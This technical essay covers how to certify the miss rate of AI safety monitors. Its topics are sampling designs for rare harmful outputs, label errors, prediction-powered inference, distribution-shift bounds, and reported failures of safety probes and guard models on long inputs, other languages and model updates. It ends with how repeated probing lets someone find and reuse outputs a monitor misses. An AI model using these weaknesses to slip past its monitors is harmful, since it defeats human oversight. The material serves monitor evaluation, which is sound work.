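Collecting enough positives is often the hardest part. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents and flag flaws in the test the agents were given, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. They calculated that about 100 verified positives would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 points, or to show that it is at least 77.8%. The exact one-sided limit agrees with the second figure, since 15 misses in 100 give an FNR of at most 22.2%.

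If one transcript in ten contains a flaw, finding 100 positives requires reading about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. The team oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but still found fewer than 100 positives for each of the four types of flaw. The table gives the results for the scanner based on GPT-5.4, weighted to correct for the oversampling.

| Type of flaw | Verified positives | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
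|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 70% | 58–84% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% | 13–51% |
| Answer open to guessing | 19 | 93% | 80–100% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74% | 42–100% |

The last two intervals extend to 100%, although the scanner missed one verified positive of each type.

An operator who cannot find enough real positives can create synthetic ones. Mohl and colleagues did this to develop their scanners, by altering tasks and prompts, but kept the synthetic cases out of the final test. Agents that had access to the solution often did the task honestly anyway and left no clear trace. When the instructions told an agent to reveal its access, the scanners nearly always flagged it, but these cases were much less realistic. Including these cases in the test would probably have made the scanners look more sensitive than they are.

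If a monitor catches all 59 of 59 synthetic positives, the 5% limit applies only to outputs from the same generator. If that generator reproduces 80% of real harm faithfully and never produces the other 20%, the FNR on real harm could be as high as 24%.

Real positives can also give a misleading estimate, depending on how the operator found them. User reports over-represent harm that people notice, and the monitor's own flags contain none of its misses.

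### Wrong labels

A reviewer who labels a harmful output as harmless removes it from the positives. This is especially damaging if reviewers and the monitor overlook the same things. Suppose reviewers overlook 10% of harmful outputs and the monitor misses all of those. Even if the monitor's FNR on the rest is certified to be at most 5%, its true FNR could be as high as 14.5%, and more labels from the same reviewers would not reveal the missed outputs. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their human graders may have missed some flaws. The graders could also see the scanners' output when they labelled the test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to repeat the scanners' mistakes.

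The opposite error, labelling a harmless output as harmful, usually makes the monitor look worse than it is. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, as in the Pinterest calculation, about half of the labelled positives are harmless. The monitor correctly leaves most of these unflagged, but each is counted as a miss. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, its apparent FNR is about 50% instead of 2%. A second reading of the outputs labelled harmful would remove most of these errors with little work, since only about 118 of 59,000 random outputs would have that label.

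If a second reading is impossible, the operator can adjust the threshold rule. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the original order-statistic rule can be too cautious when some labels are wrong. Its adjusted rule allows a less strict threshold and still limits the true error rate with high probability, but the operator needs a model of the label errors.

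## Which examples should be labelled when positives are rare?

Finding 59 harmful outputs by random sampling takes about 59,000 labels, nearly all of them on harmless outputs. The monitor's flags and scores suggest which outputs are harmful, so an operator might hope to get the same certificate with fewer labels by using them to choose which outputs to label.

### Auditing the unflagged outputs

Reviewers often read every flagged output anyway. In the running example this takes 10,000 labels and shows that exactly 980 flagged outputs are harmful. The only unknown is then M, the number of harmful outputs among the 990,000 unflagged ones:

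FNR = M / (980 + M)

Suppose reviewers also label 3,000 random unflagged outputs and find none harmful. The exact 95% upper limit on the harmful share is then 0.0998%, which allows for up to 988 missed harmful outputs and an FNR of about 50%. For an FNR of at most 5%, the number of missed harmful outputs, M, can be no more than 51. To show that, reviewers would need to label about 57,500 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. At the true rate of 20 in 990,000, a sample of that size would contain 1.2 harmful outputs on average and have only a 31% chance of containing none.

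These figures are almost the same as those for the 59-positive rule, because both tests depend on whether a sample of nearly 60,000 outputs contains a miss. Reading the flagged outputs shows how much harm the monitor caught, but most of the labelling is needed to rule out misses.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose audits of this kind for social media platforms. They argue that the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which the EU law requires platforms to report, should mean precision and recall. They calculate that estimating a share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random labels. The monitor's misses are 50 times rarer, so the same formula gives 4.75 million labels, far more than the log contains.

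Some audits label very few unflagged items. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang, 2026) uses a keyword rule that flags 23,357 of 1,986,139 newspaper articles. People checked 600 articles, 480 of them flagged, and confirmed 70.2% of the flagged ones, which is a good measurement of precision. But even if the other 120 had been a random sample of unflagged articles and none had been relevant, the rule could still have missed up to 75% of the relevant articles.

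### Stratifying by score

Stratified sampling divides the unflagged outputs into groups, or strata, usually by score, and samples each one separately. If stratum h has N_h outputs, a harmful share p_h and n_h labels, the estimate of M is the sum of N_h times the observed share in each stratum. Its variance is

Σ N_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

For a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)). *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) reports that stratified sampling cut the variance of accuracy estimates by more than 65% in several cases.

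Suppose the 10,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores contain 15 of the monitor's 20 misses, and the remaining 980,000 contain the other 5. If the operator allocates labels in proportion to stratum size, only 1% go to the high-scoring group, and the variance is almost the same as for simple random sampling. The optimal allocation sends 15% of the labels there and cuts the variance by 66%. With 20,000 labels, the standard error of M falls from 31 to 18.

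The optimal allocation depends on the unknown shares p_h, so operators first label a small pilot sample in each stratum. When misses are rare, the pilot often finds none. Fifty labels in the high-scoring group would find a miss only 7% of the time, and operators who then estimated the share as zero would wrongly conclude that the stratum needs no more labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot sample. In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. For personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments were attacks, they estimate a 15% to 42% reduction in labels.

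Stratifying also makes a good monitor more likely to pass certification. Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 high-scoring outputs and find the 15 misses. To certify an FNR of 5%, they must then label about 80,300 of the remaining outputs and find no more misses. This takes about 90,300 labels in total, and the monitor passes 66% of the time. If reviewers instead spread 91,100 labels evenly over the unflagged outputs, the monitor can pass with one miss in the sample, but it passes only 45% of the time.

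### Unequal probabilities and weights

The operator can also give each output its own probability of selection. If output i enters the sample with probability aᵢ, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of M, the number of harmful outputs, is the sum of 1/aᵢ over the harmful outputs that reviewers find. Each harmful output adds 1/aᵢ with probability aᵢ, or 1 on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every aᵢ is positive. Importance sampling applies the same idea to repeated independent draws from a distribution q instead of P, weighting each example x by P(x)/q(x).

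In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) derive the sampling distribution that minimises the estimate's variance in large samples. To estimate recall, each output should be sampled with probability proportional to √η(x) times a weight, where η(x) is the probability that the output is harmful. The weight is the recall for unflagged outputs and one minus the recall for flagged ones. At a recall of 98%, an unflagged output should be 49 times as likely to be sampled as a flagged one with the same η(x).

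Nobody knows η(x), so operators use a model's score instead. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a daily sample with probabilities proportional to each item's views times its risk score, and reweight the sampled items. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the weights very uneven. A common measure of the damage is Kish's effective sample size:

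ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000, weighting each item's chance of selection by its score raised to a power γ. Moving from γ = 0, which is uniform sampling, to γ = 1 narrowed the intervals by 46%, and γ = 2 narrowed them by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the effective sample size was only about 100 and the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

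The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can miss other problems. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less informative, the intervals widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations, yet the effective sample size rose slightly. Their dashboards therefore also track the number of positives.

### Combining the methods and adapting to labels

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses importance sampling within each stratum and gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. This removes the chance variation in how many draws land in each stratum under plain importance sampling. But it can't send extra labels to strata with many errors, so it can do worse than plain importance sampling.

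The table shows some of their results. An efficiency of 6 means that the mean squared error is one-sixth that of random sampling with the same number of labels.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
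| Private data set | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private data set | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling on the breast cancer data, where the score predicted errors poorly, and adding strata fixed this. All of these results are for total error. Even the lowest error rate in the table is about 200 times the share of misses among the monitor's unflagged outputs.

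Adaptive methods update the sampling distribution as labels arrive. Marchant and Rubinstein group examples into 256 bins by score, estimate the share of positives in each bin and revise the distribution after every batch. They tested this on seven data sets, mainly for estimating the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Their method was best or joint best on all but one data set. On a product-matching task with 1,075 negatives per positive, random and stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured informative examples. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's comparison on MNIST with 1,400 labels, an adaptive method had an efficiency of 12.8, while their own method had 9.3.

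Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) use even fewer labels in *Low-Shot Validation*. Their method alternates between recalibrating the classifier's scores and drawing a new batch of examples to label, and it matched competing methods with as few as a tenth of the labels. With 100 labels, its F1 estimate had a variance of about 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07.

Part of the saving comes from sampling only the highest-scoring examples, a range that grows each round. If a monitor flags 10,000 of a million outputs, the range would reach 180,000 outputs by the fifth round, after about 300 labels, and the other 820,000 would have had no chance of selection. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample false negatives, but find that the lower variance far outweighs the slight bias. Accepting that bias is reasonable when comparing models but not when certifying the FNR, because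 a monitor may give its worst misses very low scores.

### One miss with a large weight

In the earlier example, the operator's reviewers read all 10,000 high-scoring unflagged outputs and found 15 misses. If they label only 5,000 of the other 980,000, each of those labels has a weight of 196, and the effective sample size is about 5,100.

In 97.5% of such samples, reviewers find none of the five remaining misses. The estimate of M is then 15, the estimated FNR is 1.5%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. In the other 2.5%, reviewers nearly always find one, which raises the estimate of M to 211 and the estimated FNR to 18%. The estimate of M averages exactly 20 over all samples, which is the true value, but hardly any single sample gives an estimate near 20.

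If the low-scoring outputs contained 200 misses instead of five, the true FNR would be 18%. In 36% of samples, reviewers would still find none of the 200, and the operator would again report an FNR of 1.5% with no apparent uncertainty. An exact 95% limit for the low-scoring group avoids this error, but it allows for up to 587 further misses and an FNR of up to 38%.

Marchant and Rubinstein prove that their estimates converge to the true value and become approximately normally distributed as the sample grows. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove results about mean squared error. Neither set of results limits how often a bound computed from one finite sample is too low.

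A certificate that holds for every P also requires a minimum number of labels, whatever the scores. If reviewers find no misses and the operator wants to conclude that M is at most 51, the sample has to rule out 52 misses, even if they all lie where sampling is sparsest. If each of the 52 enters the sample independently with probability a, reviewers find none of them with probability (1 − a)^52. That probability is at most 5% only if a is at least 5.6%, and 5.6% of 990,000 is about 55,400 labels. (The earlier figure of 57,500 is slightly higher because it ignores the finite size of the log.) Sampling high-scoring outputs more heavily can only add to this minimum. The operator could use fewer labels by assuming that the lowest-scoring outputs contain no harm, but the certificate would then depend on that assumption.

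Bounds for importance sampling have the same drawback. If no weight exceeds W and reviewers find no misses in n draws, kl inversion bounds the harmful share by W · ln(1/δ)/n. A design with weights of up to 10 could therefore need 575,000 draws instead of 57,500. The empirical Bernstein bound also grows with the largest weight. The operator can cap the weights by making some draws uniformly at random. If half are uniform, no weight exceeds 2.

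### Many machine labels and a few human ones

A second AI judge could label the whole log cheaply. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct such labels. Write g(x) for the machine label. The PPI estimate of the harmful share is

λ · (average of g on the unlabelled outputs) + (average of y − λg on the human-labelled outputs)

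The second term corrects the machine's average error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator from survey sampling.

PPI helps more when the machine labels closely follow the human ones. Suppose the second judge marks 10 of the monitor's 20 misses and 0.1% of the harmless unflagged outputs, so that only 10 of its 1,000 marks are correct. With λ = 1, the variance depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree, and it is about 50 times the variance from human labels alone. The best λ is about 0.01, and it reduces the variance by only 0.5%, so the judge is almost useless here despite its low false-positive rate.

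In practice the operator has to estimate λ from the human labels, as a variant called PPI++ does. The paper introducing PPI++ says its intervals "always improve on classical intervals", but the proof applies only as the number of human labels grows. Mani and colleagues calculated the exact variance for small samples and found that PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the machine labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 human labels. They also show that using the same labels to choose λ and compute the estimate introduces bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow.

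Rare positives cause a worse failure, in which PPI++ gives an estimate of zero with an estimated variance of zero. This happens when the human-labelled sample contains no harmful outputs. The human labels then have zero covariance with the machine labels, so PPI++ sets λ, the weight on the machine labels, to zero and averages only the human labels, which are all zero. When humans label 3,000 of the monitor's unflagged outputs, the sample contains no harmful outputs 94% of the time.

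Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extend PPI to recall in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They first compute recall on the human-labelled sample. They then use machine labels to compute recall on all the data and on that sample, and add a multiple of the difference to the first estimate. With the best multiple, the estimate's variance in large samples is never higher than with human labels alone.

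We can apply their formula to a random sample from the whole log. Harmful outputs that the monitor missed account for 98% of the variance in its estimated recall, so the second judge helps only if it can pick them out. If the judge marks every harmful output that the monitor caught, half of those it missed and 0.1% of harmless outputs, the variance falls by about 2%. If it instead marks only one in 100,000 harmless outputs, the variance falls by 26%.

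### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Another approach measures the judge's error rates and solves for the true share. If the judge marks a fraction m of outputs, catches a fraction r of the harmful ones and wrongly marks a fraction f of the harmless ones, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the harmful share is

(m − f) / (r − f)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to test whether a failure rate is below a limit α, by comparing the judge's rate with f + (r − f)α. Dobi and colleagues note that for rare violations most of the uncertainty comes from f, so they plan their validation samples around harmless items. For the monitor's unflagged outputs, an error of 0.001 percentage points in f changes the estimate of M by 20, which is as large as M. Measuring f with a standard error that small would take about ten million labelled harmless outputs.

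*SCARCE* (2026) estimates a failure rate as the flagged share times precision, divided by recall, with precision and recall measured once in advance. The estimate is exact only if neither changes, which should hold, according to *SCARCE*, when harmless examples score far below the threshold. The monitor raises too many false alarms to meet that condition. If harmful outputs doubled to 2,000 and the monitor's FNR and FPR stayed the same, its precision would rise from 9.8% to 17.9%. With the old precision, the formula would give an estimate of only about 1,100 harmful outputs.

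The second judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. If people read the 1,000 unflagged outputs that it marks, they would find ten of the monitor's 20 misses, or one per 100 labels. Random sampling would find about one per 49,500. To certify an FNR of 5%, the operator would then need to label about 71,300 random outputs from the remaining 989,000 and find no further misses. The monitor would pass this test 49% of the time, compared with 31% for the simple audit of 57,500 outputs.

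## How much can a shift in the data raise the error?

When the deployment distribution Q differs from the test distribution P, the monitor's error can exceed its certified limit. The excess depends on what has changed and how far Q is from P.

### Label, covariate and concept shift

Under label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of outputs within each class stays the same, so the FNR and FPR don't change. Precision does change, because it depends on the base rate. In the running example, it rises from 9.8% to 52% if harmful outputs become ten times as common.

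Under covariate shift, some outputs become more common and others less, while the correct label for each output stays the same. This can change the mix of harmful outputs. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs in plain language and 40% of those in slang. If 95% of harmful outputs are in plain language and the rest are in slang, its FNR is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%. If the share in slang grows to half, the FNR rises to 20.5%, although no output has become harder to classify.

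An operator who knows the kinds of harm in advance can certify each one separately. The FNR on any mix is at most the highest FNR among the kinds, so the highest of the certified limits holds however the proportions change. With two kinds and δ split equally between them, certifying a 5% limit for each requires 72 positives of each kind with no misses. If slang accounts for 5% of harmful outputs and the base rate is 0.1%, finding 72 positives in slang by random sampling takes about 1.4 million labels. These limits don't cover a kind of harm that nobody listed.

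Under concept shift, the correct label for the same output changes, perhaps because the operator adopts a new policy. Suppose a new rule makes 200 formerly harmless outputs harmful, and the monitor flags only two of them, in line with its usual false-positive rate. It now misses 218 of 1,200 harmful outputs, or 18%. The outputs are the same as before, so no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

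Policies do differ in this way. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a small open model that flags harmful responses while another model is still writing them. They did not test it on RTP-LX, a benchmark of insults and slurs, because their policy treats a rude response as safe if it doesn't help with anything harmful.

### Worst-case bounds

Let e be the population error under P, and let f be the error indicator. The density ratio w is how much more likely an example is under Q than under P. As in importance sampling, weighting by w turns an average under P into an average under Q, so

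err(h, Q) = E_P[w · f]

If w is never more than B, the error under Q is at most B · e. For example, if the certified error is at most 1% and B = 2, the error under Q is at most 2%.

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of examples. The examples the monitor gets wrong are one such set, so the error under Q is at most e + TV. If the distance is 0.05, a certified error bound of 1% under P becomes a bound of 6% under Q.

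The chi-square divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under P. Because w averages 1 under P, we can write the increase in error as E_P[(w − 1)(f − e)]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this to the square root of χ² times the variance of f, which gives

err(h, Q) ≤ e + √(χ² · e(1 − e))

With χ² = 1, a certified 1% becomes about 10.9%.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they do not overlap. If we write e as sin²φ and 1 − H² as cos θ, the paper's upper bound on the classification error under Q becomes sin²(φ + θ), as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees.

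All four bounds rise with e when e is small, so the operator can substitute a certified limit for e without using up more of δ. The table shows how the bounds change as that limit falls. The rows assume shifts of different sizes, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Assumed shift | Bound | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2 | B · e | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
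| χ² = 1 | e + √(χ² · e(1 − e)) | 10.9% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| TV = 0.05 | e + TV | 6% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| H = 0.1 | sin²(φ + θ) | 5.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Only the density-ratio bound shrinks in proportion to the error e. If the monitor makes no errors on n labelled examples, e is at most about 3/n, and the limit under Q is about 3B/n. The chi-square bound gives about √(3χ²/n), which shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n. For the distances in the table, the total variation bound never falls below 5% and the Hellinger bound never falls below 2%, however small e is.

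Each bound is the best possible given only e and the size of the shift, because Q might put all of its extra probability on the monitor's errors. A shift with a density ratio of at most 2 has a χ² of at most 1, but a χ² of 1 also allows a ratio of nearly 11 on the 1% of examples that the monitor gets wrong.

Hölder's inequality gives a family of bounds between these two. For any α above 1,

err(h, Q) ≤ (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) · e^(1 − 1/α)

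At α = 2 this bound is √((1 + χ²) · e), slightly looser than the chi-square bound above, and as α grows it approaches B · e. The Rényi divergence is computed from the average of w^α. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this divergence to bound the loss on arbitrary target distributions, and *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) lists the maximum ratio and the expected ratio as special cases of it. A larger α lets the bound benefit more from a low error but makes it more sensitive to a few examples with very large ratios.

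The density ratio is infinite if deployment contains anything that P never produces. A practical compromise is to let ν be the share of deployment examples where the ratio exceeds B, and to assume that the monitor gets all of those wrong. The error under Q is then at most B · e + ν, or 3% for e = 1%, B = 2 and ν = 1%. A bound in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a similar structure, with a divergence that multiplies part of the source error and a separate term for regions where the source data give no information.

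### The shift among the positives

The FNR depends only on the harmful outputs, whose distribution is P₊ in the test data and Q₊ in deployment. The same bounds hold with the FNR in place of e if B, χ², TV and H measure the shift from P₊ to Q₊.

The slang example shows how loose these bounds can be. Changing from a 95/5 mix to an even one makes slang ten times as common among harmful outputs and raises the FNR from 2.95% to 20.5%. The density-ratio bound gives 29.5%, the chi-square bound 37.9%, the Hellinger bound 44.7% and the total variation bound 48.0%. Each bound allows for all the misses being in slang, although about a third of the misses in the original mix are in plain language.

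A shift that is large among the positives can be very small across all outputs. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the harmless outputs unchanged, the same change in the mix has a total variation distance of 0.45 among the positives but only 0.00045 overall. Its chi-square divergence is 4.26 among the positives and 0.0043 overall. Replacing every harmful output with one that the monitor misses would produce an overall total variation distance of at most 0.001.

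The density ratio does not have this problem, because it is a maximum instead of an average. If the overall ratio is at most B and the base rate goes from p to q, the ratio among the positives is at most B · p/q. That ratio can therefore exceed B only if harm becomes rarer.

These differences determine how many labels the operator needs. If the data doesn't shift, certifying an FNR of at most 5% takes 59 positives with no misses. If the density ratio among the positives may be as high as 2, the operator has to certify 2.5% on the test data, which takes 119 positives with no misses. For a χ² of 1, the operator needs about 1,310. For a total variation distance of 0.05, no number of positives is enough.

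### Distributionally robust certificates

The bounds above are simple examples of distributionally robust certificates, which bound the highest error over every Q within a chosen distance of P. Weber and colleagues proved one that holds for any classifier and any bounded loss. It uses only the mean and variance of the loss under P, so it applies to large networks without an analysis of their weights. They estimate both from a sample and report the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for a full-size image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

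One of their experiments shows when the Hellinger bound is tight. They coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and trained a classifier that learned to rely on colour. They then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If the classifier makes no errors on the original digits, the formula limits its error on the mixture to the share of swapped digits. A classifier that gets every swapped digit wrong reaches this limit.

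For most shifts the bound is looser, because it covers every distribution within the radius. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on two data sets and found a clear gap between the certified and actual errors. In the running example, when harmful outputs become ten times as common and nothing else changes, total error rises from 0.904% to 0.914%, but the Hellinger bound for a shift of that size is 2.7%.

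The bound also stops applying when the distance is too large. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) criticises a Hellinger bound in a forecasting task for this reason. The restriction doesn't matter for classification errors, because the limit has already reached 100% at that distance.

The operator still has to supply the radius. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data remains largely an open problem.

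### Wasserstein distance and verified sensitivity

Density ratios ignore how similar two outputs are. If every output in deployment differs from every test output by one character, the distributions do not overlap, although the monitor may treat the outputs the same way. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by measuring the smallest average distance the examples in P must move to turn P into Q. For text, this requires a numerical representation in which distances reflect similarity.

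If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. The error indicator has no such L, so a certificate again needs a graded loss that is never lower than the indicator. For the FNR, let s(x) be the monitor's score and τ its threshold. The loss can be 1 for a harmful output that scores below τ, fall in a straight line to 0 at τ + g, and stay there. If the score's slope is at most L_s and the positives move by at most r on average, then

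FNR(h, Q) ≤ (average loss on the positives under P) + r · L_s/g

With an average loss of 1%, a slope of 0.5, a margin g of 0.1 and a radius r of 0.01, the limit is 6%. With a slope of 50, the added term alone is 500%.

In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) obtain the slope from methods for verifying neural networks. These methods put straight-line limits above and below each non-linear unit, then carry the limits through the network layer by layer. This gives a sound upper limit on how fast the score can change. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas an exact calculation can take exponential time in the worst case.

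Their main theorem, that total error under covariate shift rises by at most the transport radius times this slope, is false as stated. The proof compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the label probabilities of the first input for both. For example, a monitor that never flags anything has a slope of zero, so the theorem implies that its error cannot rise under covariate shift. But its error equals the base rate, which rises when harmful outputs become more common.

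The argument does work for the positives alone, where the label is always "harmful". The FNR bound above is therefore valid if the radius measures the shift from P₊ to Q₊.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a bound with a separate term for concept shift, the change in label probabilities. They pair each test input with nearby deployment inputs, using the way of moving one distribution onto the other that requires the least total movement, and measure how much the label probabilities differ within the pairs. The term is this difference multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the label. This definition of concept shift applies even when the two distributions do not overlap. Earlier definitions compared the labels of the same input under both distributions, which is impossible for an input that only one of them can produce.

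### Which assumptions can data support?

The slope is a property of the network, so the operator can compute a limit on it without any data, but the limit may be too high to be useful. A simple method multiplies the slopes of the layers. If each of 32 layers can at most double a distance, the product is more than 4 billion. In experiments by Weber and colleagues on small networks, two certificates based on the Wasserstein distance became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. Chen and Xia avoid the problem by measuring distances in a network's last internal layer. Only a linear classifier comes after that, and its slope is easy to calculate.

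The transport radius is harder to establish. In d dimensions, the distance between two samples overestimates the distance between their distributions by an amount that shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size. In 70 dimensions, halving this excess takes about 10²¹ times as many examples. Chen and Xia estimate the excess by comparing halves of the same sample, then subtract it. The corrected distance was accurate in their simulations, but it can be too low, and their guarantee for it depends on unknown properties of the distributions. A limit that uses it is therefore an estimate, not a strict certificate.

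Their estimated limits were still useful. For a network that predicts enzyme stability, tested on 120 families outside its training data, most limits were just above the actual errors. For a larger network that classifies images in different artistic styles, the limits were looser but followed the same trend as the errors.

Estimating the label term requires labels from deployment. Assuming covariate shift removes that requirement, but the certificate then depends on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot test. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same obstacle in bounds for classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. These bounds combine the source error, a divergence between the two input distributions and a term that nobody can estimate. Even if the labels are stable, when harm is rare, a sample of unlabelled outputs mostly measures the shift among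 harmless outputs.

### How much do real classifiers degrade?

*Fast and Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The network was 76.7% accurate on the usual validation images and 65.2% accurate on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose makers tried to repeat the original collection procedure. Its accuracy was 24.4% on sketches, 25.4% on artistic and other renditions, and 2.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier ResNet-50 got them wrong.

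The bounds also show how large a shift must have been, given the rise in error. The error rose from 23.3% on ImageNet to 34.8% on ImageNet-V2, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.115 and a density ratio of at least 1.5 on some images. An allowance of 0.05 in total variation distance would have been too small, even though ImageNet-V2 was a careful attempt to collect the same kind of data again.

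Safety classifiers can degrade much more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were probes, small classifiers that take the monitored model's internal activations as input, and others were language models prompted to give a verdict. The long inputs contained a harmful request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code.

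| Classifier | FNR on short attacks | FNR on long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| The same type of probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The probe trained on short inputs had a 0.0% false-positive rate on harmless long inputs, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have seen nothing wrong. Changing the probe's design also helped. One design missed 3.0% of the long attacks even though it was trained only on short inputs.

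Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar drop in accuracy from one data set to another. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the data they had trained on, but detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. The probes seemed to rely on phrasing, because they still marked most prompts as malicious when the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the rest of the wording.

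A change of language can also raise the error, even for a monitor trained on many languages. A version of HaloGuard 2.0 trained on 17 languages missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi, on versions of the same conversations. If the test data were all in English, but half of the harmful responses in deployment were in Hindi and the rest in English, its FNR would rise from 4.6% to 13.4%. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, while its rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%.

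Lenin and colleagues tested the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 on six English benchmarks with the same decision rule, and its FNR ranged from 6.4% to 30.1%. The benchmarks label responses under different policies, so some of this spread may come from concept shift rather than harder examples.

The monitored model can also change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a probe and its threshold fixed while the model receives ordinary updates. The false-positive rate changed, but the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. A good ranking score after an update is therefore weak evidence that a certificate for a fixed threshold still holds.

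Some shifts do much less damage. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed whole topics from a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on them. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. The scoring method can also account for part of an apparent decline. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), a classifier that located people or devices underground had a median score of 0.656 at validation and 0.187 in a test spanning nearly three years. Part of the drop came from counting locations that no longer occurred in the data, and part from treating a neighbouring location as a complete miss.

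The results do not support any standard allowance for natural shift. The same change from short to long inputs multiplied one classifier's FNR by nearly nine and slightly lowered another's, so an operator has to measure the effect on the monitor in use. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a detector caught 86.8% of the shifts it was tested on, which suggests that some shifts will go unnoticed.

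### Inputs chosen to get past the monitor

So far Q, even if unknown, has not depended on the monitor, but it does when someone wants harmful outputs and can see which ones get through. Suppose the monitor has an FNR of 2% and each new request has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful output that it misses. The person needs 50 attempts on average to find one. They can then repeat that request with small variations, and the monitor may miss nearly all of the resulting harmful outputs. If these make up half of all harmful outputs, the FNR rises to about 51%.

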